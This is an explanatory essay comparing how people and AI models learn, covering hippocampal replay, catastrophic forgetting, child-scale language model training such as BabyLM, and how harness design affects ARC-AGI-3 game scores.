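Evidence about this storage comes from patients with damage to the hippocampus. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described H.M., a patient whose surgeon had removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. He remembered almost nothing that happened after the operation or in the weeks and months before it, but his older memories and his intellect seemed intact. Patients like him can still learn some skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, but they are very poor at learning arbitrary pairs of words.

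In experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while rats that lost it later did much better. The memory had become less dependent on the hippocampus in the meantime, a change that can take 15 years or more in people. This result contradicts the idea that the brain simply makes two copies of each memory, a short-lived one in the hippocampus and a durable one elsewhere. If it did, an animal without a hippocampus should do no better on older memories than on recent ones, because the durable copy could only fade.

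McClelland and colleagues explain the change with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores an event quickly, by greatly changing the connections among a few neurons that respond to its particular combination of circumstances. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, learns slowly through small changes to connections that many memories share. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent memories, and each reactivation changes the neocortex a little. These reactivations are mixed with other experience, like the alternating examples of A and B.

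They demonstrated the advantage in a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they presented only the new facts, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. Its answers about other birds got much worse. When they mixed the facts about the penguin with the earlier ones, the network learned more slowly, but its earlier answers hardly got worse.

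A network could avoid the damage by storing every fact in separate connections, but it would lose much of its ability to apply what it knows to new cases. When the same network learned only that a sparrow is a bird, in training that mixed this fact with the old ones, it also gave correct answers about what a sparrow can do, because it represented sparrows much as it represented robins and canaries. This overlap also allows new learning to disturb old knowledge. On this theory, the brain needs a fast-learning system with little overlap and a slow-learning system with a lot.

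Recordings from rats support the idea of replay. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once while rats explored an environment, and again while they rested or slept somewhere else. Neurons that had fired together during exploration tended to fire together again afterwards. They had not done so in sleep before the exploration, so permanent wiring alone could not explain the pattern.

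This is good evidence for replay within the hippocampus, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. McClelland and colleagues conceded in 1995 that there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex. They inferred this from anatomy, the effects of brain damage and the behaviour of their networks. McClelland has since said that not everyone accepts the theory.

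Engineers have nevertheless found the theory useful. Dharshan Kumaran of the AI company DeepMind told Research & Development World that it inspired parts of the networks that learned to play Space Invaders and Breakout at a human level. These networks stored recent episodes of play in a buffer and replayed them in mixed order, so that a run of similar events did not dominate learning. In McClelland's account, by contrast, the hippocampus keeps a compressed sketch of each experience.

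### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay requires either old examples or a substitute for them. Another approach is to protect the weights that old tasks depend on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took the idea from evidence that mammalian brains preserve old skills by stabilising the synapses involved. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the error for the new task. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the formula:

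L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of training on A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the weight mattered for A, so a weight that made no difference to A can move freely. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Because the distance is squared, the pull back towards the old value grows as the weight moves away, like the pull of a stretched spring.

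In the two-weight example, Fᵢ is the square of the change in the network's output on task A when the weight rises by 1. It is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, whose input was 0 in task A, so the penalty is (λ/2) × (w₁ − 1)². Training on B at first raises both weights, but the penalty then brings the first back to 1 while the second continues up to 2, and the network solves both tasks.

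The method does less well when both tasks depend on the same weights. Suppose that in task A both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2, and that training on A sets both weights to 1. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 0. Plain training on B would lower the first weight to 0, so A's output would fall to 1. With λ = 1, the penalty stops the first weight at 0.5. A's output is now 1.5 and B's is 0.5, so each is off by 0.5. Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both tasks, but the penalty treats each weight separately and doesn't account for how a rise in the second could make up for a fall in the first.

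Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They trained networks on successive versions of a handwritten-digit task. In one series each version shuffled the pixels differently, and in the other each version rotated the digits. They compared elastic weight consolidation with plain training and with L2 regularisation, a standard penalty that ignores which weights matter. Elastic weight consolidation greatly reduced forgetting compared with plain training, but made the networks slightly less efficient at learning new tasks. The result confirms the earlier findings on small problems, but we can infer little from it about a language model that must absorb thousands of unrelated facts, many of which depend on the same weights.

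### Continual learning in language models

Large models might be better protected against forgetting than McCloskey and Cohen's network, which had learned only a few sums. French cites a 1993 study in which a network was first trained on a random sample from a well-structured domain, and later learning in that domain caused no catastrophic interference. Language is also highly structured, so a fact that fits a model's pretraining should be fairly easy to add. A fact that is an exception to a learned pattern, such as the penguin's inability to fly, should be harder to add. However, Fellous and colleagues report that attempts to introduce continual learning into current models degrade what the models learned in their initial training.

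Researchers are trying many ways to change the weights without this damage. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites methods such as FOREVER, which replays old material using ideas from human forgetting curves, and LoRAMoE, which adds plug-in modules to limit the loss of general knowledge. AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts, restricts its edits to the "null space", meaning changes that do not alter the network's response to selected old inputs. In the first two-weight example, changing only the second weight would be such an edit, because it does not affect task A.

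*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also examines replay with material that the model produces itself. The model writes text that reflects its present knowledge, and developers mix this text with the new material. They do not need the original data, but the model can rehearse only what it still produces, including its mistakes.

Other designs separate training from use less sharply. Titans, a 2025 design, lets a network learn to memorise while it is in use. Related multi-speed designs, sometimes called nested learning, update some parts often and others rarely. They clearly resemble the fast hippocampus and slow neocortex, but the faster part still needs a way to pass on what is worth keeping without damaging the slower part.

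Two other methods leave the weights unchanged, so they overwrite nothing stored there. Developers can lengthen the context window so that a model can consult a whole day's documents and conversation at once. They can also give the model a memory file, in which it writes notes that the surrounding software supplies again in later sessions. However, a note helps only if it contains the right information and the model receives it when needed, and some of what people learn from practice is hard to write down.

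Researchers have not settled how far such methods can replace changes to the weights. Two papers from July 2026, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, address the issue in their titles.

### Which artificial system to compare with a person

Whether the model can learn something therefore depends on what the tester counts as the model. The same weights can belong to three different systems, each with a different human counterpart.

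| Artificial system | What it keeps | Closest human condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, with a fresh session for each question | Nothing from earlier questions | One sitting |
| Fixed weights and a long context | Everything in the current input, until the session ends | A day's work with notes |
| Fixed weights and a stored memory | Selected records from earlier sessions | Years in a job |

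Suppose a bookkeeper and a language model both start work at a firm with unusual rules for travel expenses. If the model gets each claim in a fresh session without the rules, it may repeat the same mistake all year. Its accuracy then reflects what it learned before it started the job, so the fair human comparison is a new bookkeeper in the first hour. With the rules and the day's corrections in its context, the model may do as well as a bookkeeper who has them on the desk. With a memory file, it can also apply January's corrections in June.

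The last match in the table is the loosest. After years in the job, a bookkeeper has a folder of notes, but their synapses have changed too, and they may notice a suspicious claim without being able to say why. A model with fixed weights and a memory file is in some ways more like H.M. with a good diary. It has a lot of old knowledge and can look up what happened last week, but its network has not changed since the first day. H.M. was better off in one respect, since he could still improve at mirror tracing through practice.

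The model sometimes has the advantage. If its weights are fixed, a model that passes a test of tax law in January will still have the same knowledge in December, while the bookkeeper may have lost some of it. A model whose weights change during the year could lose some too. Any comparison over months should therefore test both on their old skills as well as the new ones.

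## How much experience each needs: models trained on a child's share of data

According to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026), a child receives between 10⁷ and 10⁸ words during early development, while developers often train large language models on 10¹² to 10¹³. At the upper figures, the model gets 100,000 words for every word the child gets. Some recent models are trained on even more. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens come to about 24 trillion words, if a token is three quarters of a word. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need 2.4 million years to hear that many.

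From these figures, models seem to have far lower sample efficiency, meaning they need much more experience to reach a given level of performance. But the ratio doesn't measure how much text a network needs to learn what a child learns, because the model's trillions of words also cover chemistry, case law and dozens of languages, which a five-year-old isn't expected to know. To find out, researchers have trained networks on roughly a child's share of language and tested them.

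### Training on 10 or 100 million words

The best-known effort is BabyLM, a yearly research competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. They then test its grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%.

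Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. The best model they found was GPT-BERT, which learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Only about a tenth of its training text was speech to children, because the rules let entrants choose their own material.

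The human baseline comes from 20 paid raters, who each judged 335 pairs, five from each of BLiMP's 67 sets. Individual raters chose the correct sentence close to 90% of the time, and their combined judgement was right 96% of the time. The comparison favours people somewhat, because BLiMP includes only pairs on which people largely agreed. The raters were also adults, but Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. If so, GPT-BERT comes fairly close to an individual person's accuracy after training on about twice as many words as a child needs.

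However, GPT-BERT went through those words many times. Training usually takes several epochs, or complete passes through the text, and the first two competitions did not limit their number. The organisers argued at the time that people also remember what they have heard and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that this argument assumes a lot about how children learn. Replay in the hippocampus gives the organisers' argument some support, but there is no evidence that a child replays every sentence word for word.

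The organisers introduced a limit of ten epochs in 2025. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that hundreds of repetitions seemed implausible for a child and favoured teams with more computing power. Ten passes through 100 million words still expose a model to a billion words, at least ten times what a child gets.

The limit seems to matter. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) note that the original GPT-BERT models exceeded it, and they compare their own models with later versions that stayed within it.

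| System | Passes through the text | BLiMP, 10 million words | BLiMP, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-BERT | More than 10 | 81% | 86% |
| Later GPT-BERT, predicting the next word | At most 10 | 72% | 79% |
| RecursiveGPT, which reuses one block of weights | 10 | 72% | 81% |
| Individual human raters | – | close to 90% | close to 90% |

The test method may also explain part of the drop, since the later GPT-BERT models were tested by predicting the next word, and models that fill in blanks usually do better on BLiMP. But the 2025 winner in the smaller track, which fills in blanks, also scored only 71%. (Bazin and colleagues report 81% for GPT-BERT in their text and 71% in their table, probably mixing the two versions.) Networks trained on a child's number of words, with limited repetition, learn a good deal of grammar but remain well below adults.

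Each tenfold increase in text also brings a smaller gain than the last. In an earlier series of models trained on Wikipedia, the BLiMP score rose from 59% with 1 million words to 73% with 10 million and 80% with 100 million.

### Forming questions

Children also learn constructions they rarely hear. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front to get "is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had heard only short sentences might adopt the simpler rule of moving the first "is", which gives "is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule is to move the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on the structure of the sentence.

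The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from the "poverty of the stimulus": what children hear fits endless possible grammars, so they must have inborn constraints that lead them to the right one. Language models seem to challenge this argument because their designers give them no rules of grammar.

Models trained on a child's share of data do not settle the matter. Bazin and colleagues report that a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, scored 65% on a test of such constructions after training on 10 million words. It scored barely above chance on question formation, and training on 50 million words did not help. In another experiment, researchers trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words of conversation with children. One followed the structural rule in 26% of the test questions and the other in 15%, so both mostly followed the simpler rule.

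These failures count against the claim that language models have already refuted Chomsky, but they are weak evidence that he is right. This is because the networks lacked sight, hearing and anyone to talk to, as well as inborn grammar, and a better learning method might succeed with the same text. A model trained on trillions of words does form such questions correctly, but it has had far more examples than any child.

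### Speech to children as training material

Children may need fewer words than language models do because adults speak to them in a way that makes language easier to learn. A 2021 experiment by Philip Huebner and colleagues gave this idea some support. A small model they trained on 5 million words of speech to children did about as well on grammar as a much larger model trained on 30 billion words of ordinary text.

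Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, tested the idea more widely. They trained models in English, French and German on either speech to children or the same amount of Wikipedia. In English, the two kinds of text led to equal scores on BLiMP (61% for models that predict the next word). Models trained on speech to children did better on Zorro, a grammar test limited to words common in such speech, by 76% to 69%. On subject-verb agreement, models trained on Wikipedia did better in all three languages, by 80% to 64% in French.

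Questions accounted for part of the advantage on Zorro. About 40% of the English utterances to children were questions, so the models trained on this speech had more examples of questions to learn from. Padovani and colleagues then built a new test that balanced how often its nouns and verbs occurred in each kind of text, and again found no general advantage for training on speech to children.

These networks, then, do not learn especially efficiently from simple, repetitive speech. Such speech may still help children, who, unlike networks trained on transcripts, also hear the speaker's tone of voice and see what the speaker is pointing at.

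### Transcripts from children's homes

BabyLM gives every model a mixture of sources that no single child would hear. Feng and colleagues instead used recordings from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. Software transcribed the speech, which came to about 2.8 million tokens. Each family contributed from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens.

Researchers trained one model on each family's data and others on combined data from several families. Grammar improved with more data. One version of GPT-2 averaged 55% on Zorro, a grammar test, when trained on a single family, and scored 58% with the largest family and 67% with all 20. World knowledge did not improve. On a test that asks which of two continuations is plausible in a given situation, the model trained on all the families scored 50.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

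We would expect this if children learn most of what they know about objects by watching and handling them. If a ball rolls under a sofa and someone says "oh no, where did it go?", the transcript doesn't mention the ball, the sofa or gravity. But the amount of text matters too. When Feng and colleagues trained models on 10 to 200 million words of adult-child dialogue invented by GPT-4, scores on the same test rose with the amount of text. So text can teach some of this knowledge, and 2.8 million tokens is less than even the low estimate of a child's exposure.

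They also compared the models with children's vocabularies. Words that were harder for the models to predict were somewhat more likely to be words that children learn later. But this difficulty predicted the age of learning no better than a count of how often each word occurs.

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, followed this up by testing how well a model trained on one child's home generalises to others. They trained each model on 100,000 words from one of 16 children, then tested it on new recordings from all 16. Each model predicted words from its own child's home better than words from the others, by an average of 0.77 bits per word, which is equivalent to giving each word about 1.7 times as much probability.

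About 95% of this advantage came from words absent from the model's training data, such as names and household terms, which made up only about 6% of the words tested. A much simpler program, which counts sequences of up to five words, produced nearly the same pattern across homes. Mixing data from more children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, made the models better at predicting speech from the whole group but did not clearly improve their grammar.

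These models depended heavily on the vocabulary of the home that supplied their training data, whereas children who learn to talk in one household can soon talk to strangers. Feng and Frank suggest that children may have stronger built-in biases, or may get help from their senses and from other people, but they did not test either explanation. They also warn that even their full collection of 4.67 million words is much less than a child hears, and that GPT-2 is not a good model of how children learn.

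### Learning words from a head camera

Other researchers have trained models on images as well as words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, paired with transcripts of what people said to the child. One part of the network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they came from different moments. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the network gradually assigns similar numbers to the word and the sight of a ball.

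The test gave the network a word and four frames, one of which showed the right object or place. The network chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% by chance. CLIP, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that links images with text, scored 66.7% on the same test. A network trained on 61 hours of one child's life therefore came within about five percentage points of a far more widely trained system, although some of the pictures were ambiguous enough to limit any system's score.

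The result might have depended on the particular child. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children, using automatic transcripts. On a harder test with 41 categories, the best networks for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The parents of the child with the lowest score often talked to each other about things that were out of view, which gave the network fewer useful pairs of words and images. Training on about three and a half times as much video of the original child raised the score on the original test only slightly, to 63.2%.

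These experiments are good evidence that ordinary home life contains enough information for a learner with no special machinery for language to link common nouns with what they stand for. They are limited to words like "ball" and "kitchen", and Vong and Lake allowed up to 100 passes through the data, so the objection about repetition applies here too. Pictures and conversation have also not yet closed the gap in grammar. Choshen and colleagues report that no BabyLM entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, and that no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best ordinary entries.

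### Counting bytes instead of words

If sight and sound count as experience, the gap may disappear. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that a four-year-old has already taken in more data than the largest language models. His calculation assumes that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and that each fibre carries about 10 bytes per second:

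16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens, at roughly 4 bytes of text each, come to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes. On this count, the child has had about nine times as much data as the model. The least certain assumption is that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second. If it carries 1 byte per second, the two totals are almost equal.

The calculation is a fair reply to anyone who says that children learn from almost nothing. But a byte of text carries much more information than a byte from the eye, because the writer has already picked out what is worth mentioning. A child who looks at the same kitchen wall for a minute receives millions of bytes and learns hardly anything new from them. Vong and Lake noticed that the view from a child's head changes so slowly that badly timed transcripts did little harm. Filming with a high-speed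 camera would multiply the bytes without teaching a network much more.

The child's experience is also richer in a way the byte count leaves out, because a child can seek missing information by dropping a spoon to see what happens or asking what something is called. A model in pretraining takes whatever text comes next. Words are probably the better unit for questions about grammar, since most of what the eye receives has no bearing on where "is" belongs in a sentence. But a word count leaves out most of the child's evidence about how objects behave.

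### What the genome can supply

A baby also starts with an evolved prior from its genome, whereas a BabyLM network's weights usually start out random. The genome can supply at most about 0.8 gigabytes of information, because human DNA has about 3.2 billion base pairs and each is one of four kinds, which gives 2 bits per pair.

The genome holds far too little information to list the connections in a brain. On the low estimate, a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording where each one leads would mean identifying one neuron out of 86 billion, which takes 37 bits. The full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even using a single bit to mark each synapse as strong or weak would take 12.5 terabytes.

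The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who co-wrote *NeuroAI and Beyond*, made this argument in 2019 and concluded that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a plan of the finished wiring. A rule such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type" takes few bits and can specify millions of connections. Evolution therefore cannot have given a newborn anything like the weights of a trained language model. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up 0.8 terabytes, a thousand times the capacity of the genome.

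A small amount of information can still be very valuable. A short program for multiplication, for example, can replace an enormous table of answers. Animals are born with some useful information. A foal stands and walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. A few inborn rules that made a baby attend to faces and voices, or group words into phrases, might save it from needing millions of examples.

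Human designers also build some structure into a network through its layout and training procedure. But the code for these would probably fit in a few megabytes at most, so the genome can hold hundreds of times as much information. Some of the genome is used to build the rest of the body, and nobody knows how much of the remainder affects learning. The genome's size puts an upper limit on the size of the evolved prior, but we can't calculate from it how many words of experience the prior replaces.

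### What pretraining corresponds to

Whether a model learns efficiently therefore depends on which part of human history we compare with its pretraining. Childhood is the obvious choice, because both the child and the model start without knowing any language and end up fluent. If all of the model's training text counts as experience, the model is less efficient by a factor of about 100,000 or more in words. But the network starts from random weights, so its word count includes the text it needs to learn whatever evolution gives a child at birth through the genome.

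The alternative is to compare pretraining with evolution, since both are long processes that produce a system ready to learn quickly. The trillions of words a model trains on would then count as its evolutionary history, and a fair test would compare how a person and a pretrained model learn the same unfamiliar task. The model looks much better by this comparison, because it can often learn a task from a few examples in its context.

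But pretraining gives a model far more detailed knowledge than evolution gives a newborn. A pretrained model can name the capital of Mongolia and translate French, which no newborn can do, and the genome is too small to store that much detail. What people learn also does not change the DNA they pass on. Natural selection changes only which genes become more common. If roughly 100 billion people have lived and each heard 10⁸ words, humanity has heard about 10¹⁹ words, far more than any model, but almost none of this could affect the genome. So it makes little sense to compare our ancestors' total experience with a training set.

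Pretraining probably corresponds to neither evolution nor individual learning. It gives a network general habits for processing language, some of which a child may have from birth, and it also supplies facts that a person would get from years of reading. Both end up in the same weights, and nobody can say which of the trillions of training words produced which. So no single figure describes how efficiently a model learns. We can only compare learners over a stated period, with a stated starting point and test.

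The BabyLM experiments train networks from random weights on about as many words as a child encounters. These networks learn much of English grammar, but usually less than a child does, and they fail on some constructions that children master. The child also has an evolved prior, senses and interaction with other people, so the difference can't all be due to a better learning rule in the brain.

### Whether slow learning means less ability

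Some philosophers and scientists think that how much experience a model needs has no bearing on how intelligent it is. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. A reader's comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reply to the objection about sample efficiency, which is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year.

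The reader, Elisa Freschi, replies that a baby and a model are too different for this comparison. She thinks the simplest explanation is that the baby recognises a pattern, while the model relies on the amount of data. This goes too far as a general description, because BabyLM models judge most new sentence pairs correctly after a modest amount of text, but it fits the networks that adopted the wrong rule for questions. Her objection also matters because a learner with enough data can do well by having met something similar to almost every test item, so what a good score means depends partly on how much training the learner had.

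The chess example avoids this problem by assuming that the two masters are equally good. That is easy to check in chess, because the masters can play each other and will soon reach positions that neither has seen. Equal ability is harder to check for a model that has read much of the internet, because the tester may not know whether it has seen the questions before. If the model does equally well on material that is certainly new, Chen and his colleagues are right that its slow learning does not count against its present ability.

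Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so measuring it means counting the length of the training as well as the performance that results. Suppose two chess masters play equally well, but one took fewer years to reach that level. If they started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard each year, Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent and expect that player to do better when they both take up a new game.

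## Learning an unfamiliar game: people and models given the same task

A new game is a convenient test of learning speed because researchers can measure how much play each learner needs before it wins. Early comparisons used Atari video games. In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues, and separately Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, pointed out that people learn such games within minutes, while deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a neural network) needed hundreds of hours.

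The people, however, began with relevant knowledge, while the networks started from random weights. People playing a new game already expect to climb ladders, pick up keys and avoid spikes. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues removed such familiar cues from a simple game, and people took much longer to finish it.

Like people, large language models bring prior knowledge to a new game, which the models gain from pretraining. Researchers can now give the same unfamiliar game to both.

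### The games and the people who tested them

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games made for this purpose. It succeeds Chollet's ARC puzzles and comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and depend only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals.

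Players get no instructions about what the controls do or how to win. The first level of every game is easy, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public game called LS20, in which the player carries a symbol to a goal. The player has to discover that the symbol must match a target, that touching a certain marker rotates the symbol, and that each refuelling station works only once.

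The foundation tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one, though individual players often failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

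### From moves to a score

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. If the baseline is 40 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 100%, and one that takes 80 scores (40/80)² = 0.25, or 25%. The test stops an agent at five times the baseline, which is 200 actions here, so the lowest score for finishing this level is 4%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but no game can score more than 100%.

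Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each gets 25%. A low score therefore doesn't show whether an agent failed to understand a game or understood it slowly.

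The baseline is also better than a typical person's performance, because it is the median number of actions among people who completed the level and leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

In another respect, the score may put people at a disadvantage, because it counts only moves, not the time or reasoning behind them. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they had a reason to hurry but not to limit their moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a person little time or effort, and people who knew that every press counted toward the score might have pressed fewer keys.

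### One model, two scores

The best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later the best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The table gives scores on 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers for testing.

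| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

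OpenAI had pointed out these features in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

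OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own test of Astra supports OpenAI's explanation. Astra's weights were the same in both setups, yet even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

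The foundation defends the Standard harness by arguing that it treats all developers equally and that a future general AI should manage with such a simple interface. Equal treatment is a good reason to use it for comparing models with one another. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment before and did not have to start each move with only their written notes.

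In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need more exploration than people even on games they could solve. The foundation observes that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

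### Games rewritten as text

Some of the models' early trouble may have come from the grids. A person sees shapes at a glance, while a language model that receives the grid as text has to find them among 4,096 separate symbols. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiG-bench* by rebuilding five of the public games as short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games in March, finished every level of all five. It took an average of 29 steps per level, and people took 47. The medians were almost equal, at 24 for the model and 23 for people, so a minority of long human attempts probably explains most of the difference in the averages.

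However, the text versions changed more than the games' appearance. Some of the original puzzles depend on space in ways that a line of text can't reproduce. The harness also kept the model's private reasoning between moves, which the official one didn't, so the improvement could come as much from memory as from the absence of grids.

DiG-bench itself consists of 70 new text games with stranger rules. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. For every game, at least one person won on their first attempt, while the best single model in the main test, Claude Opus 5, beat 50 games. But this compares one model with the best of several people on each game, many of them puzzle enthusiasts. If we also take the best model for each game, the models' total rises to 57.

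Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games, but it beat 69 when Battleday and colleagues gave it the rules in plain language. It could nearly always use the rules but had difficulty finding them. Newer models find the rules more often. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness at its highest reasoning effort.

### Models that write their own simulators

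Other harnesses give a model tools as well as memory. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a computer program. Schema checks the program against every move so far, and the model can then search for a solution inside the program without using up real moves. If the game departs from the program's prediction, Schema stops the plan so the model can revise it.

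Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with Schema and 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness, which also let it run code and keep notes. In a separate test on the ten hardest games, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write its theory in prose instead of as a program, and its score fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. On one level, where pieces had to fit together without overlapping, it took 1,219 actions with prose and 279 with a program.

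Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, built a similar harness but let the model decide when a program was worth writing. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games, and Opus 5 used 61% fewer actions than the human baselines. Lehmann and colleagues also ranked the models against recordings of people's first attempts, giving each game equal weight. GPT-5.6 Sol's rank was 98.5 and Opus 5's was 100, so the models compared well with both strong individual players and the median.

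More accurate programs did not always lead to better play. A program can predict the effect of every move and still specify the wrong goal. When Tycho automatically repaired every program that made a wrong prediction, the programs became much more accurate, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83%, compared with 88% when it chose for itself when to ask for help.

These results are weaker evidence about models and people than Astra's. They all come from public games, which are easier than the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* rejects public-game scores as a measure of progress because developers can adjust a harness to suit those games. The human testers also had no computer on which to write a simulator. A programmer who could test a plan in software before making a move would probably need far fewer moves too.

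### Reasoning models, reinforcement learners and people

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with newer systems and with the older kind that needed hundreds of hours on Atari, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include. It used a different set of grid games. Thirty-two adults each learned six games in a brain scanner. They saw only coloured squares and had to infer the rules.

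Botos and colleagues gave the same games, as text, to eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. The models learned entirely in context. The team also tested DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning system, and EMPA, a program that starts with a built-in list of the rules such games can have and works out which ones apply.

| Learner | Levels solved | Median steps for a repeat win |
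|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 64% | 34 |
| DDQN | 28% | 189 |

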